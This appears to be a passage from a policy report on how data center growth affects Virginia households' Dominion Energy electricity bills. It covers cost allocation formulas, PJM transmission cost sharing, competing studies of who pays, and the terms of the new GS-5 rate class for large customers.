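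The fuel charge covers fuel for Dominion's own plants and the electricity it buys from others, and Dominion earns no profit on it. In July 2026 the charge rose to 3.765 cents per kilowatt-hour (Saller, 2026, *Another Data-Center-Driven Rate Increase from Dominion*). The increase added about $8 a month to a typical bill, but recovering everything Dominion was owed would have added about $22. Dominion proposed to borrow the rest, and on September 29 the SCC approved bonds for $1 billion of unpaid fuel costs (Locke, 2026, *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs*). Saller expected customers to pay about $2 a month toward the bonds.

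Riders are separate charges for particular costs. *The Path to Affordable Power* (Gonzalez and Wilson, 2026), a report for Clean Virginia, explains that they put more of the risk of overspending on customers than base rates do. If Dominion overspends on something in base rates, it can't automatically recover the excess. With a rider, it adds any shortfall to a later year's charge. Excluding fuel, riders grew from nothing in 2007 to $46.38 a month in July 2025, while base rates rose by about $2.

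Some riders, such as those for coal ash cleanup and rural broadband, have little to do with data centers. A program to bury local lines, part of the local grid rider, will cost the average household $4.88 a month in 2026, according to Clean Virginia (2026). Data centers do affect the clean-energy riders, because state law sets Dominion's renewable energy target as a percentage of its sales. If Dominion sells more power to data centers, it has to buy or build more renewable energy, though data centers help pay for it.

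### How PJM divides the cost of regional lines

Transmission appears twice on the July 2025 bill, as $9.70 in base rates and $9.69 in the T1 rider, which together make up about 13% of the total. Before the SCC divides these costs among Dominion's customers, PJM decides how much of a regional line Dominion's zone pays for.

For the largest lines, PJM uses what it calls a hybrid method. It divides half of the cost by each zone's share of peak demand, and the other half by how much each zone is expected to use the line:

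zone's cost = ½ × line's cost × share of peak + ½ × line's cost × share of flow

If a line costs $100 million a year, a zone with 15% of the region's peak demand and 60% of the line's flow would pay 15% of one half of the cost ($7.5 million) and 60% of the other half ($30 million), or $37.5 million in total. Customers elsewhere would pay the other $62.5 million. PJM divides the cost of smaller reliability projects by flow alone, and the cost of each utility's supplemental projects stays in that utility's zone.

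Other states object to paying for lines that serve Virginia's data centers. In a May 2026 complaint, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) asked FERC to charge the cost of reliability projects driven by data centers directly to the zones responsible. That would be fairer to Maryland, but it could raise Virginia households' bills unless the SCC charged the extra cost to data centers.

FERC also approves the formula that sets what Dominion may collect for its own transmission lines. Dominion has to file with FERC even for small changes, as it did in April 2026 over retiree benefits (Dominion Energy, *Single-Issue Filing to Modify OPEB Expense in OATT Attachment H-16C*, 2026). Virginia law treats these federally approved costs as reasonable. The SCC therefore can't reduce the total, but it can decide which customers pay it.

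### How the SCC divides Dominion's costs

For transmission, Dominion uses a method called 12 coincident peaks, or 12CP. It takes the hour of highest demand on the whole system in each month and measures how much of that demand came from each class:

T = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₂) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂)

Here *T* is the class's share of the cost, *d* is its demand in each of the 12 hours, and *s* is the system's total demand in the same hours.

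For power plants, Dominion uses "average and excess". It divides part of the cost by average use and the rest by how far each class's demand rises above its own average. In its standard form, the formula is:

G = L × (a ÷ A) + (1 − L) × (e ÷ E)

*G* is the class's share, *a* is its average demand, and *e* is its excess demand, which is its own highest demand minus its average. *A* and *E* are the totals for all classes. *L* is the system's load factor, its average demand divided by its peak. If the system's demand never changed, its load factor would be 1 and each class's share would depend entirely on its average demand.

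The choice of formula matters because households and data centers use power differently. Suppose a utility has only these two classes. Households draw 4 GW on average and 10 GW on the coldest morning of the year, and their demand at the 12 monthly peaks averages 7 GW. Data centers draw 4 GW all the time. The utility's load factor is 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57, and households account for all 6 GW of the excess.

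| Method | Households' share | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|
| One annual peak | 71% | 29% |
| Average and excess | 71% | 29% |
| 12 monthly peaks | 64% | 36% |
| Average use only | 50% | 50% |

The average-and-excess method gives the same result as the annual peak method here because households reach their highest demand at the same time as the system. The results would differ if the customer classes peaked at different hours. Using 12 months instead of one helps households because it includes mild months, when they use much less power and data centers use the same amount. In 2021 the Virginia State Corporation Commission approved a move toward using more months to divide transmission costs.

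No formula is simply correct. To serve homes with electric heating, a utility has to keep plants that sit idle for most of the year, so it is reasonable for those homes to pay for those plants. But data centers use plants in every hour, and a new data center adds its full demand to the peak. In its November 2025 order, the SCC decided that data center growth justified starting to move away from the average and excess formula. Dominion has to present three alternatives at its next base rate review, including one that uses peaks from at least six months.

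The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) expects other methods to lower households' share. The Thomas Jefferson Institute complains in *The SCC Decides Dominion's Rates and Profits Go Up* that political pressure in such reviews always favors homeowners over businesses. The example supports both points, because using 12 peaks instead of one lowers households' share by seven percentage points without any change in how much power anyone uses.

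Regulators can check a division of costs by comparing rates of return. A class's rate of return is what it pays beyond its operating costs, as a percentage of the investment assigned to it. For 2024, Dominion's study found a return of 6.28% overall, and 3.01% on transmission alone, for the customers who will form GS-5, the new class for very large users. Both were the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting. The other customers in GS-4, the existing class for large users, returned 20.75% overall, a difference that was hidden when the two groups were combined.

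The transmission figure is less reliable because the study used the average and excess method, while Dominion's transmission rates use 12CP. Even so, SCC attorney Andrew Major argued in July 2026 that there was a "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers whichever method the commission chose (DiGangi (2026), in *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

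A formula based on past meter readings also works poorly when a class is growing quickly. New data centers take years to fill, so at first the formula gives them only a small share of the cost of the lines Dominion built for them. The SCC addressed this in its July order on the T1 rider. Its version of 12CP accounts for expected growth and for a rule that new GS-5 customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission demand, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. Utility Dive reported that this change cut the increase for a typical household from $2.90 a month to $0.94.

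### One new line, paid for in two ways

In a hypothetical example, a utility's one million households draw 5 GW at the peak, other businesses draw 3 GW, and data centers draw 2 GW. The existing network costs $1 billion a year, which the utility divides among the three groups by their share of peak demand. Households therefore pay half, or $500 million a year.

New data centers then add 2.5 GW and need a line that costs $100 million a year. The peak is now 12.5 GW, and households account for 40% of it. If all customers share the cost of the line in proportion to their share of the peak, households pay $40 million a year, or $3.33 a month each. If the new data centers pay the full cost of the line, households pay nothing for it.

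But the new data centers also help pay for the old network. Households' share of its cost falls from $500 million to $400 million, so they pay less overall even if they help pay for the new line. They would no longer save money if the growth required much more equipment.

| Yearly cost of new equipment | Households pay, if everyone shares it | Households pay, if new data centers cover it |
|---|---|---|
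| $100 million | $440 million | $400 million |
| $250 million | $500 million | $400 million |
| $500 million | $600 million | $400 million |

At $500 million, each household pays $8.33 a month more than before the data centers arrived. The break-even cost is $250 million because that is $100 million per added gigawatt, the old network's average cost. Growth lowers other customers' bills when new equipment costs less per gigawatt than the existing system, and raises them when it costs more. New equipment often costs more because customers have already paid off part of the old equipment, which was bought at older prices.

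Data centers can therefore spread fixed costs over more users, as the industry says, while households' bills still go up. Higher bills don't necessarily mean that data centers should pay for all the new equipment. In the $500 million case, charging them for all of it would leave households $100 million better off than if no data center had come. If the new data centers paid for half of the equipment directly and everyone shared the rest, households would pay the same as before. The SCC has said it wants an allocation that is "fair and reasonable — but not excessive", according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*.

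### Five channels

With a separate rate class like GS-5, the SCC can calculate data centers' share of costs and set their rates to match. This works better for some costs than for others.

| Channel | Where households would see it | Can a separate class close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection equipment | Transmission charges | Yes, if the rules assign the equipment to data centers |
| Shared transmission | Transmission charges | Partly |
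| Shared generation | Base rates and generation riders | Partly |
| Wholesale prices | Fuel charge and base rates | Mostly not |
| Stranded cost | Base rates and riders | Partly, while contracts last |

**Direct connection equipment.** The cost of connection equipment is the easiest to assign, because a substation and a short line may serve only one customer. A utility can charge that customer for them before construction, using what regulators call a contribution in aid of construction. The direct-connect policy that the SCC ordered in July 2026 would do this and keep the cost out of the shared total. But it won't apply to lines the SCC has already approved, such as the Germanna line in Culpeper County, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026). The policy also needs a rule for dividing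 the cost if a second data center later connects to equipment the first one paid for.

For area-wide transmission lines such as Aspen–Golden, a separate rate class would pay a share of the cost based on its share of peak demand, but households would still pay their share. The SCC may consider charging some of these costs directly to GS-5, although that charge would not apply to data centers served by cooperatives, which also add to the need for the zone's shared lines.

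Dominion's planned gas plant in Chesterfield is an example of shared generation. Dominion asked the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) for a new rider to collect the plant's financing costs during construction, at about $0.60 a month for a typical household. In February 2026 the rider was on hold while the SCC considered a challenge to the plant. The SCC could give GS-5 a larger share of such costs by changing the average and excess formula, but households will pay some of the plant's cost as long as any of it remains in the shared total.

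Some large customers can also leave the standard generation rate and pay a price based on PJM's wholesale market. The SCC's staff and Dominion agreed that this shifts costs to other customers if the market price is below the standard rate and the customers on market rates use more power than Dominion needs to buy from the market. Below that limit, the arrangement can help other customers, because data centers take on part of Dominion's exposure to market prices. The SCC told Dominion to keep enrollment within the limit.

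**Wholesale prices** affect the fuel charge through the cost of energy. Suppose a utility supplies 100 units of electricity at 3 cents each, and data centers then add 25 units that it must buy at 6 cents each. The average cost rises to 3.6 cents. If everyone pays the same fuel charge, it rises 20%, even for customers who haven't used more power. Putting data centers in a separate class with its own fuel charge could prevent this, but it couldn't stop them from pushing up the market price of the power Dominion buys for households.

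Capacity costs reach the bill more slowly. Saller expected PJM's higher auction price to raise the next fuel charge, but the SCC rejected Dominion's request to move capacity purchases into that charge. Those purchases remain in base rates, so an auction price may not affect household bills until after the next two-year review. The SCC has also left PJM capacity costs out of the minimum generation charge for GS-5.

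The state could assign more of these costs to data centers. In February 2026, Senator Louise Lucas, a Democrat from Portsmouth, asked the SCC's staff what would happen if GS-5 customers paid for all of Dominion's net capacity purchases in PJM's auctions, plus the cost of financing new local connections until they are in use. The staff estimated that a typical household would save about $5.52 a month in 2027 and GS-5 customers' bills would rise by 15.8% (Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026)). This would shield Dominion's households from much of the auction price, but it wouldn't lower that price for cooperatives or anyone else in PJM. The law that Governor Spanberger signed in May directs regulators to assign costs to data centers, but an earlier version could also have made data centers cover capacity purchases, according to Inside Climate News.

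**Stranded cost** is the cost of equipment built for demand that never arrives or leaves early. In the example above, suppose the utility builds the $100 million line and the new data centers never open. The peak stays at 10 GW, and households pay $550 million, half of the larger total. The unneeded line adds $4.17 a month to each household's bill. The SCC can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent imprudently, which leaves shareholders with the loss. But if the spending looked reasonable when the utility committed to it, customers usually pay.

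A separate class can reduce this risk with long contracts, minimum payments, deposits and exit fees. GS-5 contracts will last 14 years, but transmission lines and power plants often last 40 or more. If a data center closes in year 15, other customers may still have to pay much of the cost of equipment built for it, unless a new customer takes its place.

### Cooperative customers

Virginia's 13 electric cooperatives have about 730,000 customers, compared with Dominion's 2.66 million. Because members own the cooperatives, any money left over from serving a data center can go toward lower rates or refunds. From 2007 to 2024, cooperative rates rose by an average of 26%, while Dominion's rose by 63%, according to Gonzalez and Wilson. Those increases reflect utilities' costs in general, so they don't show how well cooperatives protect households from data center costs.

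Cooperative customers face the same regional transmission costs and wholesale prices as Dominion's customers. Most cooperatives own few power plants, so higher market prices can reach their members sooner unless the cooperative has long-term supply contracts. GS-5 and the new rules on direct connections don't protect cooperative members, so each cooperative needs its own terms for data centers.

Stranded costs are a particular danger for a small cooperative because it has fewer customers to share them. If a data center left behind equipment that cost $20 million a year, a cooperative with 100,000 customers would have to collect an average of $200 a year from each. The same cost would average about $7.50 a year across all of Dominion's customers. A cooperative therefore has even more reason to make a data center pay for its equipment in advance.

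## Are households already paying for data centers?

Households have probably been paying for data centers since at least 2025, but data centers account for only part of the rise in Virginia's electricity bills. Available estimates suggest they add a few dollars to a monthly bill that has grown by more than $45 since 2023.

### Why bills have risen

A Dominion household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month paid $90.59 in 2007. In 2023 it paid about $134, based on the average rate in *The Load Factor Effect* (Ahern, Alberg and colleagues, 2026). By July 2026 the bill had passed $180, according to Clean Virginia. It rose about as much in those three years as in the previous 16.

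General inflation accounts for most of the earlier increase. Gonzalez and Wilson report that Dominion's rates rose 63% between 2007 and 2024, while overall prices rose 51%. Data center growth can't explain much of the increase before 2020, because Virginia's total electricity demand was essentially flat from 2006 to 2020, according to JLARC.

Between 2007 and July 2025 the typical bill rose by about $59. New charges for offshore wind, solar, onshore wind and storage made up about $18 of that, fuel about $11, and the new transmission rider about $10. Some of these costs are still rising for reasons unrelated to data centers. Gonzalez and Wilson cite a Dominion estimate that federal tariffs will add $690 million to the cost of its offshore wind farm through 2026.

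In spring 2025, Dominion already cited growing demand as one reason for its request to raise the fuel charge by $10.92 a month. About $4 of the increase came from the end of an earlier credit. The company attributed the rest to a cold January, higher expected fuel prices, and PJM capacity costs, which it said reflected rising demand in the region and in its own territory (WYDaily (2025)). It did not single out data centers, but they account for most of the demand growth in its territory.

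### The November 2025 increase

The SCC's order of November 25, 2025 raised the typical household bill by $11.24 a month in January 2026 and will add another $2.36 in January 2027. Dominion had asked for $14.73 and $4.84.

Virginia law requires the State Corporation Commission (SCC) to set rates that give a utility the opportunity to recover reasonable costs and earn a fair return. In 2023 and 2024, Dominion earned less than the 9.7% return the SCC had authorized for its shareholders, and no party disputed this. The SCC also wrote that Dominion faced the same rising costs for materials and labor as other businesses.

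Many members of the public told the commission that the increase was mainly a subsidy for data centers. The commission replied that it tries to divide costs appropriately among all customer classes. Dominion blamed inflation, according to WTVR's *As Dominion Energy bills increase, company points to inflation* (2025).

Inflation was one cause, but the new rates also include some costs linked to data centers. The SCC let Dominion count its expected spending on data centers and the revenue from them for projects with signed service agreements or with construction letters that were signed or pending. It left the rest of Dominion's data center forecast out of the rates. The rates also cover the capacity Dominion buys through PJM. The SCC did not specify in its order how much of the $11.24 is due to data centers.

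### Do data centers pay what they cost?

JLARC published the most detailed independent study of this question in December 2024. It hired Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), a consulting firm, to check the rates at Dominion and at two cooperatives that serve many data centers. E3 calculated its own split of Dominion's costs among its customers and compared it with the company's.

| Customers | Generation: E3 | Generation: Dominion | Transmission: E3 | Transmission: Dominion |
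|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 40% | 41% | 53% | 55% |
| GS-4, the class with most data centers | 26% | 26% | 18% | 16% |

The two versions were close, and JLARC concluded that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them, but the small differences went against households. With E3's percentages, a typical household would have paid roughly $2 to $3 less than the $90 a month it paid for generation and transmission in 2023. This estimate is very rough because JLARC rounded the percentages.

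JLARC's conclusion covers only how existing costs are divided, not what the total would have been without data centers.

E3's check was also limited because it covered all of GS-4, which included factories and other large businesses, so it could not have shown how little the future GS-5 customers contributed. The return from these customers in 2024 was 6.28%, less than a third of the return from the rest of GS-4, and the gap on transmission was even wider.

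The GS-5 customers covered their operating costs and part of the cost of capital. Their 6.28% return isn't directly comparable with the 9.7% authorized for shareholders, because it also has to pay lenders, who accept a lower return. These customers therefore probably fell somewhat short of their full cost overall, and further short on transmission. This is better evidence about data centers than JLARC's comparison of whole classes, though it depends on the average-and-excess method Dominion used to divide the costs.

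### Clean Virginia's complaint about the formula

In their report for Clean Virginia, Gonzalez and Wilson argue that the average-and-excess method makes households pay too much for power plants. They say it divides costs almost entirely by peak demand, even though Dominion builds most of its plants to run throughout the year.

Figures in Ahern and colleagues' study, which a data center developer paid for, support the technical part of this claim. The table shows each customer class's share of the electricity that Dominion's Virginia customers used in 2023, of the sum of all the classes' peak demands, and of costs under Dominion's method.

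| Customers | Electricity used | Class peaks | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 37% | 51% | 51% |
| GS-4 | 29% | 18% | 18% |

The cost shares are almost identical to the peak shares, so the "average" part of the formula makes very little difference.

It is harder to say whether this is unfair, because households do cause much of the peak. But a utility that builds an expensive plant to run all year does so partly to save fuel, and customers who use power all year get most of that benefit. An SCC staff expert found that if Dominion built a lot of new generation for data centers, the method would probably assign data centers less than their fair share of the cost.

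Gonzalez and Wilson say that several participants in the rate case, including SCC staff, preferred a "probability of dispatch" method. It would spread a plant's cost over the hours when the plant is likely to run, then charge each customer class for its use in those hours. Households would pay less for plants that run around the clock and more for plants that run mainly on very hot or cold days. Dominion will keep its current method until at least 2028, and the SCC did not require it to study this alternative.

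Gonzalez and Wilson also object to charging customers for financing while a project is under construction. If a plant takes five years to build, today's households pay financing costs for data centers that haven't opened. When the data centers open, they help pay for the plant, but households don't get their earlier payments back.

These are good reasons to change the formula, but Gonzalez and Wilson don't estimate how much the current formula adds to a household's bill.

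### JLARC's estimates for 2030 and 2040

JLARC also asked E3 to model how future growth would affect bills. Researchers at the University of Virginia forecast demand, and E3 estimated which power plants and transmission lines the state would need. E3 then ran the model without any new data center demand to separate the effect of data centers from other costs.

E3 modeled two scenarios, one in which Virginia meets all of the forecast demand and one in which it meets half, and ran each with and without the Virginia Clean Economy Act. The table shows the monthly increase for a typical Dominion household, in 2024 dollars.

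| Scenario | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| All demand, with the clean energy law | $23 | $37 |
| All demand, without it | $22 | $33 |
| Half of demand, with the law | $7 | $14 |
| Half of demand, without it | $6 | $14 |

JLARC thought meeting all the demand would be "very difficult" and that even meeting half would be difficult. Gonzalez and Wilson convert the highest figures into annual costs of as much as $276 by 2030 and $444 by 2040. The arithmetic is correct, but these results are for the scenario JLARC considered hardest to achieve.

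PJM's 2026 forecast falls between the two scenarios. The University of Virginia researchers expected the state's electricity demand to double within ten years if nothing limited its growth. PJM expects the Dominion zone's summer peak to rise about 70% in ten years. The two forecasts measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the lower scenario is now too low.

Other changes since 2024 point to higher costs. E3 assumed state and federal laws would stay the same, but Congress has since cut tax credits for wind and solar, and new tariffs have raised equipment prices. PJM's capacity price has hit its cap in three straight auctions. JLARC's estimates also left out many of the lines Dominion would need within its own zone, a category that includes the new 500 kV loop in Loudoun County.

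E3 assumed that Dominion and the SCC would keep dividing costs as they did in 2024. The GS-5 class and the new treatment of transmission costs should make data centers pay more of those costs, so households' share of any given increase should be smaller than E3 calculated. But JLARC warned that even a separate class might not protect households from higher energy prices.

Growth can also make existing rates inaccurate between reviews. In a JLARC example, Dominion assigns households 55% of costs, but data centers grow so quickly that households' correct share falls to 52%. Households would then pay nearly 6% too much until the next review. Regulators can fix such errors. In 2019, after federal regulators approved a different way of dividing transmission costs in Dominion's zone, households' transmission costs fell by about 10%.

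### The cost of connecting data centers

JLARC found that Dominion's contracts protect households from the cost of substations on the local distribution system. But a large data center often needs new high-voltage equipment too, and Dominion adds the cost of that equipment to the transmission charges that all customers pay. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, looked at this transmission cost, which JLARC's check of existing rates didn't isolate.

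The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Connection Costs Loophole Costs Customers Over $4 Billion to Connect Data Centers*, a September 2025 brief by Mike Jacobs, traced these costs through utilities' presentations to PJM. Jacobs counted projects that utilities needed only to connect data centers, then checked whether the data center's owner had paid for them. He found 130 such projects from 2024 in seven states, costing $4.36 billion in total. Virginia had 60 of them, costing $1.99 billion. Data center owners paid for only six of the 130.

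Gonzalez and Wilson report a similar total for Dominion. It planned at least 88 transmission projects solely for data centers from summer 2024 to 2031, at a cost of more than $2.4 billion. Another 37 projects, which would cost $3.3 billion, might be partly for data centers. Some of these projects are probably in Jacobs's count too, so the totals shouldn't be added.

There is strong evidence that utilities spread these costs across all customers, but the brief's title overstates the immediate effect. The $4.36 billion is the cost of building equipment for projects that utilities approved in 2024, and customers pay for it over decades.

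If customers pay about 10% of equipment's price in the first full year, Virginia's $1.99 billion in projects would cost them $199 million. Households pay about 55% of Dominion's transmission costs and use 28.8 million megawatt-hours a year. If Dominion's customers paid for all the projects, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $3.80 a month for them once everything was in service. The actual amount should be lower because cooperatives pay for part of the zone's network.

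This estimate also leaves out what data centers contribute to the rest of the network. Jacobs's figures show that households help pay to connect data centers, but not that households would pay less overall if the data centers weren't there.

### The case that growth lowers bills

The main evidence for the industry's side is a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. The study, which the US Department of Energy funded, found that growth in electricity demand tended to lower average retail prices across states. The likely reason is that growth spreads fixed costs over more sales.

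The researchers have since updated the work. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) reports that the main findings largely held, but describes the link between growth and prices as mixed and uncertain. The July 2026 version, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), includes data through 2025 and examines more closely how the effect of growth varies.

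The study is useful evidence against the idea that growing demand always raises bills, but much weaker evidence about households in Virginia. Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026) focused on national and state trends rather than on individual utilities or types of customer. A state's average price can fall just because it gains customers who pay low rates.

Suppose households buy 60 units of electricity at 14 cents each and data centers buy 40 units at 8 cents. The average price is 11.6 cents. If data centers then buy another 40 units at the same price, the average falls to 10.6 cents, although nobody's rate has changed. If households' rate also rose 5%, to 14.7 cents, the average would still fall to 10.9 cents, so the state's electricity would appear cheaper even though every household paid more for it.

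Low prices could also be a cause of growth rather than a result of it, because companies that use a lot of power prefer places where it is cheap and plentiful.

Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), a report for the trade association of investor-owned utilities, also found that, with one exception, data centers had not triggered retail rate increases. It attributed the Northeast's increases to wholesale markets and California's mainly to wildfires. But data centers could add to an increase without triggering it, and they can affect those wholesale markets.

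### The industry's case in Virginia

The Data Center Coalition says its members are committed to paying their full cost of service. In the 2025 rate case, its witness recommended a shareholder return of 8.9% for Dominion, but the SCC allowed 9.8%. A lower return would have reduced bills for households as well as data centers.

CloudHQ, a data center developer that also took part in the rate case, paid E3 to study Dominion's rates in 2023. JLARC had used the same consulting firm. CloudHQ reviewed the report before publication, but Ahern and colleagues say the conclusions are their own. They found that data center growth had saved a typical household about $2 a month.

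Their calculation had four main steps:

1. They started with the $7.6 billion a year that Dominion's customers paid for their service.
2. They removed 1,589 MW of data center demand. This was the difference between PJM's 2018 and 2023 forecasts of the 2023 peak, and they attributed all of it to data centers.
3. They estimated that Dominion could have avoided $704 million a year in costs for gas plants, solar farms and transmission.
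4. They divided the remaining costs among the remaining customers.

Dominion's method assigned these data centers about $763 million of its costs, $59 million more than the estimated cost of serving them. Other customers benefited from the difference. Ahern and colleagues then tried 2,187 combinations of assumptions, and in 98% of them the actual household rate was lower than it would have been without data centers.

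But the calculation appears to leave out fuel. The $7.6 billion must include it, because the study's household rate matches Dominion's full published rate. Yet fuel isn't on the list of costs that Dominion could have avoided, which covers building and maintaining plants, pipelines and lines. Data centers of this size would use about 12.5 million megawatt-hours a year. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, their fuel would cost about $375 million. Even if solar farms met a fifth of their needs, fuel would still cost about $300 million, about five times the $59 million difference.

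If the calculation leaves out fuel, correcting it could easily turn the $2 saving into a cost. Testing 2,187 combinations doesn't resolve this, because none of them changes that part of the method. The study explains how data centers could lower other customers' bills, but it is weak evidence that they did so in 2023.

Ahern and colleagues also point out that Dominion's 2023 household rate of 13.4 cents was well below the national average of 15.9 cents. But Dominion's rates could be low for many reasons unrelated to data centers, including the age and type of its power plants.

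### Does the finding hold when supply is scarce?

Both studies mostly cover a period when PJM had plenty of spare capacity. The high capacity prices began in June 2025, so Ahern and colleagues' 2023 figures predate them, and the Berkeley Lab data include only seven months of them.

JLARC found that new customers, even large ones, had not previously raised other customers' costs, because demand grew gradually and the system had enough spare plants and lines. It did not expect this to continue, because meeting even half of the forecast demand would require 80% to 90% more generating capacity in Virginia by 2040.

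A shortage also raises the price of electricity that customers were already using. If data centers push the market price up by $10 per megawatt-hour, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month will pay $10 more each month if its utility buys all its power on the market, or $2 more if the utility buys only a fifth. In 2024, Dominion got about 20% of its energy from market and other purchases, so its own plants protect households from much of the increase. They will provide less protection if demand grows faster than Dominion can build new plants.

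Later research supports this distinction. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that demand growth has coincided with lower prices nationally, but that planned data centers are already raising prices in PJM. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a research review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, warns that costs could shift to consumers because companies can build data centers faster than utilities can build power plants and lines. According to Utility Dive, PJM's market monitor attributed 9% of the region's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026 to data centers' effect on capacity costs alone.

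The Berkeley Lab result therefore describes the recent past across the country reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to Virginia in 2026. It could apply again if new power plants and lines catch up with demand, or if data centers pay for enough of them.

### What is measured, modeled and disputed

Household bills, the electricity each customer class uses and the price of connection projects are all measured. Dominion's returns from each class are also calculated from its accounts, but they depend on how it divides shared costs among the classes. None of these figures shows what households would have paid without data centers, so every estimate of that comes from a model.

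The estimate closest to households' current bills comes from the Virginia State Corporation Commission staff's letter to Senator Lucas. The staff estimated that a typical household would save $5.52 a month, about 3% of a $180 bill, if GS-5 customers paid for Dominion's capacity purchases and some financing costs. They also estimated that bills for the four other main business classes would fall by 2.9% to 3.7%. State government accounts would save $8.3 million a year and local governments $19.1 million.

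The $5.52 is an incomplete measure of what data centers cost households. The true cost could be smaller, because Dominion might have needed to buy some capacity even without data centers, and because the estimate doesn't count the money they contribute toward older plants and lines. But the estimate also excludes the cost of shared transmission lines and any increase in energy prices, which could make the true cost larger. A net cost of a few dollars a month seems most likely, but the evidence isn't good enough for a precise figure.

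People also disagree about what data centers should pay. The industry considers it enough for them to cover their share of the system's average costs. Clean Virginia wants them to pay all the energy and infrastructure costs they cause, which is a stricter test when new equipment is expensive. Utilities don't normally apply that test to new housing developments or hospitals, which also add to demand. The best reason to treat data centers differently is the size of a single campus.

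## What have regulators and lawmakers done to protect households?

Virginia has adopted several rules on what data centers pay for electricity, most of them in the 11 months before Senator Perry released SB843. Her complaint that the industry had grown "without guardrails for years" is fair for the period before November 2025. By October 2026 it was only slightly out of date, because the strictest new terms apply only to contracts signed from January 2027 and regulators still hadn't decided who pays for the largest shared lines. The new rules also deal mainly with money, and none limits how many data centers Virginia approves.

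### GS-5

In November 2025, the Virginia State Corporation Commission approved the terms of GS-5, Dominion's new rate class for its largest customers. The class starts on January 1, 2027.

| Term | What the SCC approved |
|---|---|
| Size | At least 25 MW of measured or contracted demand on one contiguous site |
| Steadiness | A load factor of at least 75% |
| Contract | 14 years, including up to four years to reach full demand |
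| Minimum charges | 85% of contracted demand for transmission, 85% for distribution and 60% for generation |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, with up to 70% off for good credit |
| Leaving early | An exit fee that covers the minimum charges for the rest of the contract |
| Cutting back | Up to 20% of contracted capacity at no cost, and another 30% if a different customer takes it over |

The load factor test requires average demand to be at least 75% of the peak. This keeps most large businesses that slow down at night out of the data centers' class, but a factory that runs around the clock could end up in it.

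The 14-year contract and collateral requirements in GS-5 apply to customers who sign an electric service agreement and first take service on or after January 1, 2027. The minimum charges also cover existing large customers, except those Dominion was serving before January 1, 2016. Customers had signed service agreements for more than 12 GW by the end of October 2026. They appear to avoid the new contract and collateral terms, but their older agreements include some collateral and guaranteed payments. The roughly 43 GW at earlier stages would come under the full GS-5 terms if those customers sign in 2027 or later, so developers had a reason to sign before the end of 2026.

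The 2016 exemption probably covers little demand. Dominion's data centers drew about 1.4 GW even in 2019, so the exempt sites likely drew less than a gigawatt at the cutoff, though some may have grown since. The SCC accepted that these older customers present different risks and costs.

A second exemption covers only the generation minimum. It applies to customers who, at the start of 2025, were buying power from a competitive supplier, were on a rate that lets Dominion interrupt their service, or had formally told Dominion that they would do either. New customers who choose a competitive supplier must still pay the generation minimum. The SCC reasoned that Dominion must plan and build power plants years ahead for large customers, whoever ends up selling them power.

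### The bill for a half-used contract

If a data center contracts for 100 MW but uses a steady 50 MW, Dominion would bill it for 85 MW of transmission, 85 MW of distribution and 60 MW of generation. The prices below are invented to show how much this changes the bill.

| Charge | Price per kW per month | Bill for the 50 MW it uses | Minimum bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | $2 | $100,000 | $170,000 |
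| Transmission | $5 | $250,000 | $425,000 |
| Generation | $10 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | | $850,000 | $1,195,000 |

The minimums raise this customer's monthly demand charges by 41%, to about 70% of what it would pay if it used the full 100 MW. It pays fuel charges only on the power it uses.

Minimums like these would affect many of Dominion's customers, who drew only about 40% of the capacity in their service agreements at the 2025 peak. But the SCC let existing customers lower their contracted demand once, without penalty, before GS-5 starts. A customer that had reserved far more than it needed could shrink its contract instead of paying for the unused part. That would lower Dominion's guaranteed revenue but give planners a more realistic figure for how much power the customer intends to use.

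The 100 MW customer would post $150 million in collateral, or as little as $45 million with the full credit discount. A data center of that size costs about $3 billion to build, so the collateral is modest for the developer, though far larger than the $250,000 deposit on an engineering study. Dominion returns one-fourteenth of the collateral each year. At the invented prices, the minimum charges come to $14.3 million a year, so $45 million would cover a little over three years of them if the customer went bankrupt soon after opening. Customers with strong credit get the discount because they are less likely to go bankrupt, but a credit rating made at the start may not hold for 14 years.

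The customer's right to reduce its contract is another gap. With 36 months' notice, it could drop to 80 MW without finding anyone to take the other 20 MW. Its minimum for transmission would fall from 85 MW to 68 MW, but Dominion would still have the equipment it built for 100 MW. Other customers would have to cover the difference until new demand used the spare capacity. That might happen quickly in Loudoun County, but it could take a long time in a rural county with one large campus.

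### What GS-5 leaves open

The main criticism of GS-5 is that it makes data centers pay for the capacity they reserve, but their payments may not cover what that capacity cost to build. The minimums set the fewest megawatts Dominion can bill them for, but the price per megawatt still comes from dividing the cost of the whole network among customer classes.

For example, Dominion might build a substation and a short line for the 100 MW customer. If they cost $40 million and customers pay about 10% of that a year at first, the yearly cost is $4 million. At the invented price, the customer's minimum transmission charges are $5.1 million a year, which covers this cost and leaves $1.1 million for the shared network. If the equipment costs $100 million, the yearly cost is $10 million, and other customers pay the remaining $4.9 million even if the data center meets every term of its contract.

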